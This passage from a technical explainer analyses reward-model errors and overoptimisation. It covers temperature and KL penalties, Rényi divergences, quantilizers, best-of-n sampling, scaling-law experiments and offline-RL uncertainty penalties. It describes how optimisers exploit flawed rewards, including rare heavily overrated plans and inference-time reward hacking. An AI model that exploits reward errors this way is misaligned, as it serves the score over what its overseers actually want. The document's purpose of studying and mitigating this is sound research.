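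The covariance can also change sign. Suppose the true returns of a large set of plans follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and r̂ equals the true return for 999 plans in 1,000. The remaining plans each have a score of 10 but a true return of 0.

| Temperature τ | True return, r̂ correct for all plans | True return, one plan in 1,000 misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
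| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Lowering the temperature helps until it reaches about 1.8, but lowering it further quickly becomes harmful. The best temperature depends on how common the misjudged plans are and how high their r̂ scores are, and engineers usually don't know either of these.

### Independent and correlated errors

The learned return equals the true return plus an error. The covariance of the learned and true returns is therefore the variance of the true return plus the covariance of the true return with the error. If the errors are independent of the true returns, the second term is zero and lowering the temperature always helps.

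When errors are independent of true return, exp(r̂/τ) equals exp(r/τ) × exp(error/τ), so the policy selects for true return exactly as strongly as it would with a correct reward. This requires many plans with each size of error. The greedy planner in the earlier calculation compared too few plans, so rare independent errors could still lower its true return.

If the true returns and the errors are both Gaussian, the covariance is the same at every temperature. Let the true returns have a standard deviation of 1, let the errors have a standard deviation of s, and let c be their correlation. The true return then changes by (1 + cs)/τ compared with the reference policy. The table gives the changes at τ = 1.

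| Standard deviation of errors | Correlation with true return | Change in learned return | Change in true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | +5 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.25 | +4 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | +3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.75 | +2 | −0.5 |

Larger independent errors inflate the learned return but don't change how much cooling raises the true return. Cooling lowers the true return only if c, the correlation between the errors and the true returns, is below −1/s, where s is the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the true returns. The errors must therefore vary more than the true returns and be strongly negatively correlated with them. This can happen when r̂ omits a serious kind of harm, because the worst plans are then the most overrated. In the two-corridor example, the standard deviation is 0.65 for the errors and 0.41 for the true returns, and the correlation is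 −0.99.

### Which reward errors do the robustness theorems cover?

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that a policy's return plus its entropy bonus equals its worst-case return over a set of changed rewards. A soft policy maximises this sum, so it has the highest worst-case return. They describe the set as containing rewards that aren't much smaller than the original ones. The set depends on the policy, so an imagined adversary can see which actions the agent favours before changing the rewards.

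Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, showed that this description is too generous when there is a finite list of actions. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which r̂ overrates action a, so the true reward is r̂(a) − Δ(a). With a plain entropy bonus, the set contains only errors for which

sum of exp(Δ(a)/τ) over all actions ≤ 1

Every term is positive, so with two or more actions each term must be below 1 and every Δ must be negative. The guarantee therefore applies only if r̂ underestimates the true reward of every action. With two actions underestimated by the same amount at τ = 1, each true reward must be at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 above its estimate.

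Brekelmans and colleagues get a more useful result with a KL penalty. The condition becomes

sum of ρ(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) over all actions ≤ 1

and the true return is then at least the learned return minus τ times the KL divergence from ρ. This follows from the soft value formula, which gives the highest average that any policy can reach after paying the KL penalty. With Δ in place of the Q-values, it says

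average of Δ under π ≤ τ KL(π from ρ) + τ ln[sum of ρ(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ)]

When the condition holds, the last term is zero or negative, so r̂ can overrate the policy by at most the KL penalty. In a task with several steps, the condition must hold in every state.

This set allows r̂ to overrate some actions, within two limits. First, no Δ(a) can exceed τ ln(1/ρ(a)). At τ = 0.5, this bound is 0.69 for one of four equally likely actions and 3.45 for an action that ρ takes once in 1,000 times. Second, r̂ can't overrate the reference policy on average, so it must underrate some actions to balance any it overrates.

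The faulty door violates the second restriction at every temperature, because r̂ overrates one door and underrates none. The inequality still gives a weaker guarantee if we subtract its last term. If we treat each path as a single action, with a uniform reference and τ = 0.5, the robot is guaranteed to earn at least 1.15 − 0.88 = 0.27, and it actually earns 0.462.

In the KL version of the theorem, a higher temperature enlarges the set of reward errors covered but lowers the guaranteed return. Eysenbach and Levine had concluded, oddly, that a higher temperature might make a policy less robust. With a plain entropy bonus, the guaranteed return includes the bonus, which grows with τ, so the true rewards have to be higher to reach it. Using a KL penalty toward a uniform reference policy instead gives the same policy and removes this problem.

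Eysenbach and Levine also tested their theorem on four simulated control tasks, scoring each policy by the worst reward in the set. The soft policies did well and the ordinary ones failed. However, at τ = 1 this worst reward is r − ln π, whose average is the return plus the entropy. The test therefore measured the objective that only the soft policies were trained to maximize, so it provides little evidence about errors in a reward model.

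Their experiments with changed environments are more informative. In one, a simulated robot inserted a peg into a hole, and an optimiser chose the worst place to move the hole. Both kinds of policy succeeded almost every time with small shifts. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the soft policy succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the hole. Both failed with larger shifts. In another task, only the policy trained at the highest temperature succeeded under large disturbances. The theorem for changed dynamics also requires training on a different, more pessimistic reward, which is hard to compute in general.

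*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of rewards, there is a training reward for which the soft policy does best under the worst-case reward in the set. That training reward is the logarithm of this robust policy's action probabilities, so engineers would have to find the robust policy first.

### Randomness and trusted policies

With only an entropy bonus, a high temperature makes the policy nearly uniform. This protects the agent from errors in r̂, but it also makes the agent choose each dangerous action about as often as any other. If the empty door opened onto a staircase and a fall had a true reward of −10, the uniform policy would earn −1.8 on average. A walking robot that chose its joint torques at random would soon fall.

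With a KL penalty, a high temperature instead returns the agent to the reference policy. Suppose the reference is a trusted policy that goes left half the time and, when it does, opens the empty door 2% of the time, so it opens that door 1% of the time overall. When it goes right, it chooses each door equally often. The table uses the original faulty score of 1.5 and a true reward of 0 for the empty door.

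| Temperature τ | True return, uniform reference | True return, trusted reference |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.304 |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.926 |
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.936 |
| Infinite | 0.70 | 0.94 |

At τ = 0.5, the trusted reference raises the guaranteed return from 0.27 to 0.87. With the staircase, the trusted policy itself still earns 0.84. But the temperature has to stay fairly high, because the softmax multiplies the odds of choosing the faulty door over the best door by exp(0.5/τ). At τ = 0.1 this factor is 148, which outweighs the faulty door's small reference probability.

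### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL guarantee fails completely if the average of exp(Δ/τ) under the reference policy is infinite. This happens at every temperature when the overestimates are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of an overestimate above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high learned return and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true returns aren't heavy-tailed, such a policy's true return is almost no better than the reference policy's. The policy behaves like the reference nearly all the time but very occasionally chooses a plan whose learned return is enormously overestimated.

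For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. Raising the probability of errors above a threshold t to 10/t adds about 15 to the learned return, whatever the threshold, because those errors average 1.5t. The last column uses a different measure of divergence, explained below.

| Threshold t | Probability of a larger error, reference | Probability, new policy | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
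|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 13.8 |

We can make the KL divergence as small as we like by raising the threshold. If the errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, raising their mean by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 15²/2 = 112.5.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that an agent will find them. A planner that samples 256 plans from the reference will almost never draw a plan with a probability of one in a billion. An optimiser that follows the gradient of r̂ towards higher scores might find such a plan much sooner.

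Kwa and colleagues also proved that lowering the temperature towards zero raises the true return without limit if the errors are independent of the true returns, neither is heavy-tailed, and the true returns have no upper limit. Without independence, this can fail even if r̂ is correct on average at every level of true return. In one of their examples, r̂ makes errors only for plans with true returns between −1 and 1, so the plans with extreme learned returns come almost entirely from this group. Selecting for them more strictly then can't raise the average true return above 1.

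To test whether real reward models produce scores with heavy tails, they examined two public models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores of the chat model's text looked roughly Gaussian. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous but consistent with light tails.

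They then searched directly for text that the larger model scored highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02, so the exploit in the theorem wouldn't be worthwhile here.

These measurements describe the scores, not the errors, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible text. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors and true returns probably aren't independent in practice, which could explain why language models show overoptimisation even when the scores have light tails.

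Capping r̂ removes its heavy upper tail but can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for the size of very large gains or losses.

### Rényi penalties

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with a *Rényi divergence* of order α, where α is above 1:

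D(π from ρ) = ln[sum of π(a) × (π(a)/ρ(a))^(α−1)] / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/ρ, while the Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio, so a very large ratio raises the Rényi divergence a lot even for an action that π rarely takes. In the table above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises with the threshold while the KL divergence falls.

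For order 2, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the increase in the learned return to √(exp(D) − 1) times the standard deviation of r̂ under the reference, where D is the divergence. The errors in the example have a variance of 0.75. If the learned return varied only because of these errors, raising it by 15 would require a divergence of at least ln(1 + 15²/0.75) ≈ 5.7 for any threshold.

The policy that maximises the learned return within a Rényi limit gives each action a probability proportional to

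ρ(a) × (r̂(a) − m)^(1/(α−1))

where m is a cutoff, and it never takes actions that score below m. At order 2 the weight grows in a straight line. An action scoring 10 points above the cutoff gets ten times the weight of one scoring 1 point above it, relative to ρ. A softmax at τ = 1 would give it exp(9), or about 8,100 times the weight.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting the Rényi divergence also limits how much the learned return can grow. The proof doesn't show that the true return improves. It also helps little with the faulty door, where the problem is a single wrong score rather than a heavy tail. A Rényi penalty still gives the highest-scoring door the largest increase in probability relative to the reference.

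In their main experiment, they trained a small language model on scores from one reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each training score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the scores generally rose and levelled off. The results were similar when the policy learned to exploit a reward model directly by producing meaningless text.

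The experiment is limited as evidence because it used a stronger reward model in place of the true reward and the same penalty coefficient at every order. The Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence for the same pair of policies, so some of the extra stability could come from a stronger penalty rather than a better kind of penalty. A comparison with larger KL coefficients would help separate these two explanations.

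### Quantilizers

A planner can limit large probability ratios directly instead of penalising them. Jessica Taylor proposed this method, the *quantilizer*, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem using the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market, with an objective that ignores whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks the actions of the reference policy ρ by r̂, keeps the top fraction q of the reference probability, and samples from the actions it kept in proportion to ρ. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the top 10% of what the reference policy would do. It never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy does. Quantilizers are the limiting case of the Rényi method as α goes to infinity, where only the largest ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference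 policy's matters.

With the trusted policy from the two-corridor example as the reference, the quantilizer gives these results:

| Fraction q | Probability of opening the empty door | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

At q = 0.5, the robot earns more than the trusted policy and more than any softmax in the earlier table. It still benefits from the correct scores, which favour the best door over the two on the right, but it can open the faulty door at most twice as often as the trusted policy. This advantage disappears if q is too small. With a uniform reference, the robot earns only 0.50 at q = 0.5.

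*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee. If r̂ overrates the reference policy by at most k on average and never underrates an action, the quantilizer's true return is at least its learned return minus k/q. In the example with q = 0.5, k is 0.015 and the learned return is 1.01, so the true return must be at least 1.01 − 0.03 = 0.98, which is exactly what the robot earns. The guarantee contains no exponential, so it holds for heavy-tailed errors as long as their average is finite.

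Other assumptions about the errors favour other methods, as Carey proved:

| What engineers know about the errors | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| r̂ underrates actions by at most a known amount | A quantilizer |
| r̂ overrates actions by at most a known amount | Either the greedy policy or the reference policy |
| No limit in either direction | The reference policy |

All three cases also assume that, under the reference policy, r̂ exceeds the true reward by at most k on average. Engineers therefore need evidence that the reference policy scores well on the true reward, not only on the learned one.

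Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty rewards, using human demonstrations as the reference. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so an ordinary learner leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the ordinary learner on all three tasks. They did much better than imitating the demonstrations on the hopping task, at q = 0.01, but somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee. The quantilizers there learned from a limited set of demonstrations, so they only approximated the policy that the guarantee covers.

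A planner should apply the limit to whole plans. If it quantilizes each of 20 actions separately with q = 0.5, a harmful sequence can become up to 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as under the reference policy. Quantilizing complete plans once with the same q at most doubles that probability.

Engineers also have to choose q and find a reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related agent for faulty rewards and leaves open how the agent could set its own threshold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Human demonstrations are one source, but they cover only tasks that people can already do.

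*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that methods that limit optimisation will reduce performance too much, because they restrict all of an agent's planning. The size of the reduction depends on the reference policy. With a correct reward, the quantilizer in the two-corridor example earns 0.998 at q = 0.5, because its reference policy already opens the best door about half the time. But if the reference policy produces an excellent plan only once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes that plan at most once in 10,000 attempts.

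## What does text generation show, where the dynamics are known exactly?

Text generation lets researchers study reward errors without dynamics errors, because the dynamics are known exactly. A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a planning problem. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the transition adds that token to the end of the text. This transition is known and deterministic, so engineers don't have to train a dynamics model whose errors a planner could exploit. If the planner still produces a bad response, the error is in the reward model, in the estimates of future reward, or in a search that missed a better response.

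### Soft Q-values for tokens

Engineers often train a language model to maximise r̂ minus a KL penalty for departing from the original model. The original model is then the reference policy ρ, and the best policy has the form derived earlier:

π(token) is proportional to ρ(token) × exp(Q(token)/τ)

Here τ is the weight of the penalty. A reward model for text usually scores only the finished response, so every earlier step earns zero. With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, the soft Q-value is

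Q(token) = τ ln[average of exp(r̂/τ) over the responses ρ would write after that token]

The formula is exact for text because the only randomness is the choice of later tokens, which the new policy controls. In the section on planners, a similar formula gave the gamble too high a value because the agent couldn't control the coin.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, use a small example to show why the plain average reward is not enough. After token A, every response scores 0.1. After token B, the original model writes an ending that scores 1 in 5% of cases and an ending that scores 0 in the rest. The average is therefore 0.1 for A and 0.05 for B. At τ = 0.1, however, the soft Q-value of B is 0.1 × ln(0.05 × exp(10) + 0.95) = 0.70, because the new policy will almost always choose the good ending. If the original model picks A and B equally often, the two kinds of Q-value lead to these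 expected rewards:

| Penalty weight τ | Guided by average rewards | Guided by soft Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 0.1 | 0.439 | 0.997 |
| 0.01 | 0.106 | 1.000 |

With average rewards, lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the result much worse, even though the reward and the dynamics are correct and the only error is in the value estimate.

Rafailov and colleagues also use the softmax formula in reverse, to get Q-values from a policy. Before its final softmax, a language model computes one number for each possible next token, called a *logit*. If we include the term τ ln ρ in the Q-value, the logits are soft Q-values, and every language model is the optimal soft policy for some reward function. Even a model that writes nonsense is optimal for a reward function that favours nonsense.

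The reverse reading has a practical use. For each token,

τ ln[π(token)/ρ(token)] = reward + V(text after the token) − V(text before it)

Summing this over a response cancels every V except the prompt's. Two responses to the same prompt share that value, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. Engineers can therefore fit π to human comparisons without training a separate reward model, a method called *direct preference optimization* (DPO).

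### Guiding a model as it writes

Engineers can also leave the original model unchanged and train a second, often smaller, network to estimate Q-values. At each step, the system multiplies the original model's token probabilities by exp(Q/τ), rescales them to add up to 1, and draws the next token.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) gives two ways to train such a network. The first samples complete responses from the original model and labels every partial response with the final reward. The second updates each estimate from the estimates for the next token, as Q-learning does. Zhou and colleagues point out that this method learns the original model's average reward, which fails in the example above.

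Q♯ predicts the whole distribution of final rewards. In a maths problem the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the network only has to predict the probability p that the original model would reach a correct answer. The soft Q-value is then τ ln[p exp(1/τ) + 1 − p], and one trained network works for any τ. The training data include partial responses written by the guided model, because a network trained only on the original model's text could be inaccurate on the text it later scores.

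The two methods treat the same probabilities quite differently. Suppose the original model would finish correctly 60% of the time after one token and 50% after another. At τ = 0.1, average rewards multiply the odds of the better token by exp(1) = 2.7, and soft Q-values multiply them by only about 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. With success rates of 10% and 1%, the factors are 2.5 and 10. Average rewards therefore push the model hard even where it would probably succeed anyway, which may explain much of the difference in KL divergence in the results:

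| Original model and test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, average rewards | Accuracy, Q♯ | KL, average rewards | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. The guiding network, with 1 billion parameters, also raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%. Q♯ was only slightly more accurate than guidance by average rewards, but it had less than half the divergence. When Zhou and colleagues lowered τ far enough, guidance by average rewards did worse than the original model. The reward was a check of the final answer, so a faulty reward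 model can't explain this result.

### The penalty weight and the sampling temperature

Users of a language model can often set a "temperature" themselves, but this is not τ. The user's setting, T, divides the logits just before the model draws a token. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so the weight of a token becomes

ρ(token)^(1/T) × exp(Q(token)/(τT))

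Lowering T strengthens the influence of both the original model's token probabilities and the learned reward, while lowering τ strengthens only the reward's influence. Suppose the original model picks token A, with a Q-value of 0, 80% of the time and token B, with a Q-value of 1, 20% of the time.

| Penalty weight τ | Sampling temperature T | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
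| 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 |

Halving τ makes the better-scored token more likely, but halving T makes it less likely. Zhou and colleagues used τ = 0.1 and T = 0.8 in the same experiments. Setting T close to zero gives the model's most probable token at each step, which may not be the one with the highest learned reward.

### Choosing the best of n responses

The simplest planner for text needs no value estimates. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n complete responses from the original model, scores each with r̂ and returns the one with the highest score. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the resulting probability of a response, if no two responses have the same score:

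n × F^(n−1) × ρ(response)

where F is the share of the original model's responses that score lower. With n = 16, a response at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and one in the middle about 2,000 times less likely. Like a quantilizer, best-of-n therefore limits how much more likely any response can become, here to a factor of n. Its KL divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for 16 responses and only 5.91 for 1,000.

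### The 2022 experiment with a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring the true reward would have required very many human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs, then optimised a language model against each one and scored the results with the gold model.

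In both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the language model moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves for the gold reward were

best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data with up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

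The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 responses. Doubling β moves the peak to a divergence of 1.56, or about 12 responses. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so a moderate change in the quality of the reward model can change the best n a hundredfold.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

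The fall in gold reward also rules out the mildest case, in which the errors are independent Gaussian noise. By the covariance rule, the gold reward would then keep rising with the learned one. Some errors must therefore have been larger or more systematic than such noise.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It helped a model stop before the gold reward peaked but did not raise the peak. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they used no penalty in their other experiments.

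These were GPT-3 models, and the gold model had the same architecture as the reward models trained on its labels. Its labels, unlike people's, contained no noise. More recent work has repeated the main finding with other models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Overoptimisation therefore occurs even without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a new curve that explains 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-n and for exponential reweighting of the original model.

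### Where the best n lies

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains the rise and fall with two opposing terms. The loss from having too few good responses shrinks roughly as 1/n. The loss from errors in r̂ can grow as √n × ε, where ε is the root mean square error of r̂ on the original model's responses. This √n × ε limit follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, because best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the original model. With ε = 0.05, the limit on the average error is 0.5 for 100 responses and 5 for 10,000.

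Huang and colleagues prove that the loss does grow this way in some tasks. Balancing the two terms gives a best n proportional to ε^(−2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, so if the reward model's error falls to a tenth, the best number of responses rises by a factor of about 4.6.

They then tested best-of-n with 8,192 responses per problem, using Phi-3-Mini as the original model. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single response.

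| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU (maths and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

Even at this n, most reward models helped. Only the smallest made results worse, and only its drop on GSM8K was clearly larger than the margin of error. The table doesn't show whether a smaller n would have been better, but on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, accuracy rose at first and then fell as n grew. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K.

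Huang and colleagues propose a method that gives responses weights that rise linearly with the learned reward above a cutoff, like the order-2 Rényi policy in the previous section. Its result on GSM8K was +0.9 instead of −5.6. The comparison favors their method, because they chose its best setting but kept n fixed for best-of-n. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which we can calculate the best n exactly. The learned reward x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled to a maximum of 1. It rises until x = 0.92 and then falls to zero.

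| Responses n | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 13 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

The best n is 12 or 13, which tie. The average true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point when the true reward rises and then falls as the learned reward increases. Khalaf and colleagues state this as a theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too general. If the true reward is 1 when x is between 0.8 and 0.95 or between 0.9998 and 0.99995, and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.49 for 10 responses, 0.02 for 100 and 0.47 for 10,000. Engineers who raise n until quality drops may therefore stop at the first of several peaks.

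### Softening the choice

*Soft best-of-n* draws n responses and picks one by a softmax over their scores, at temperature τ. A temperature near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one gives a random response from the original model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that at a fixed τ, the distribution of the chosen response approaches the KL-penalised optimum as n grows, so drawing more responses doesn't strengthen the optimisation indefinitely. In the last example, with τ = 1/12, the average true reward settles at about 0.66 for very large n, whereas with ordinary best-of-n it falls towards zero.

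Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, written by a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. They reversed the learned ranking among the best 5% of summaries. With about 50 or more summaries to choose from, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

A more realistic test used reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. AlpacaRM, an established reward model, supplied the gold scores for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell, a suitable temperature reached the peak without the later decline. Where the learned reward was misleading from the start, the original model was the best choice. Finding the right temperature requires true scores for a sample of responses, or at least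 a way to compare settings.

The results also depend on how success is measured. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge responses by how often they win a pairwise comparison instead of by average reward. Best-of-n can still overoptimise on this measure, but they prove that a simple variant avoids this and that some earlier alternatives are not optimal.

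### What changes when the dynamics are learned

These results show that a perfect dynamics model would not prevent overoptimisation of r̂, but the numbers don't transfer directly to a robot. When a text planner picks one of 1,000 responses, the user receives exactly the response that r̂ scored. A robot that picks one of 1,000 simulated plans also selects for errors in the simulation, and its actual movements may differ from the ones it scored. Its true reward could therefore peak at a smaller n, even with an equally good reward model.

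The soft Q-value formula doesn't transfer either, because it overrates gambles when the outcomes of actions are random.

Experiments are also much easier with text than with a physical robot. A program can return to any partial response and finish it differently, and a gold model can score every result. Researchers can't put a robot back in the moment before it fell, and they have to carry out a plan to check its true reward.

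Language models lose part of the advantage of exactly known dynamics when they do more than write a single response. A model that runs a program or talks with a person can still compute exactly how its own tokens extend the text, but to plan further ahead it has to predict what the program or person will send back.

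## Which other safeguards against reward and model errors work?

A higher temperature and a KL penalty both limit how strongly a planner favours its highest-scoring plans, regardless of why the scores are wrong. Most other safeguards target a particular source of error. Engineers can lower the scores of plans that enter unfamiliar states, restrict which plans the planner considers, or ask people to correct the models before the agent acts.

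### Penalising uncertain predictions

Sometimes engineers have only a fixed set of recordings, perhaps because collecting more would be dangerous. The dynamics model is then most reliable near the recorded states, and no new data will correct its mistakes elsewhere. Two methods from 2020 keep the planner away from the unreliable regions.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every simulated reward:

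penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the dynamics model is for that state and action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The right weight follows from an exact formula for the gap between the predicted and the true return. This gap is γ times the discounted sum of one difference per simulated step. Each difference is the average true value of the next state that the model predicts, minus the average true value of the next state that would really follow.

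If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values of two states differ by at most the effective horizon h. The expected value of the next state under the model therefore differs from its expected value under the environment by at most h × u(s, a), if u(s, a) is at least the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions. With λ = γh, the penalised return is never higher than the true return for any policy, including the one the planner chooses.

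This guarantee weakens as the horizon grows. Suppose u is 0.01 everywhere. At γ = 0.9, λ is 9 and the penalties add up to 0.9, while the highest possible return is 10. At γ = 0.99, λ is 99 and the penalties add up to 99 out of a possible 100, so the guarantee is almost uninformative.

The guarantee also needs a valid upper limit on the error, which nobody has for a neural network. Yu and colleagues instead used the model's predicted variance. This makes the penalty small when the model is confidently wrong, and large when an outcome is random, even if the model predicts the odds perfectly. In their experiments, the method still outperformed both planning without a penalty and earlier methods that learn from recordings without a dynamics model.

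*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead classifies a state-action pair as *known* if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most some α, and as *unknown* otherwise. It then modifies the model so that any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of −κ at every step. With rewards between −1 and 1, κ = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the discounted return from HALT is −100.

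The drawback is that the planner gives up any good plan that passes through an unknown pair. If the model is exact for every known pair and the planner finds the best policy in the modified model, the lost return in this example is at most 200 × 0.99^T, where T is the number of steps before the truly optimal policy first reaches an unknown pair. This bound is 73 if T is 100, and 1.3 if T is 500. On standard tests, Kidambi and colleagues report that their method got the best results in 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, compared with 5 for the strongest earlier method.

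Yu and colleagues point out that a soft penalty, unlike a hard threshold, lets the agent take a few risky actions and return to familiar states without ending the simulation. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines uncertainty penalties and early termination in one framework. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulations that enter unknown regions and gives zero reward from then on, instead of a large negative reward. This deters the agent only if it would otherwise expect a positive total reward. An agent that loses a point at every step would get a higher total by ending the simulation early.

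Neither original method protects against errors in r̂. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that both assume a known reward function. In the two-corridor example, the dynamics model predicted the garbled image with probability 0.1, which gave the empty door a predicted value of 1.2. With a correct error estimate of 0.1, the penalty lowers this below the best door's value of 1.0 for any λ above 2. But if the dynamics model is correct and r̂ scores the empty door at 1.5, the penalty is zero and the robot opens that door. *Survival Instinct* proves a guarantee for a variant of MOReL that also learns its reward. That variant learns from rewards recorded in the data, which is much easier than learning from human comparisons.

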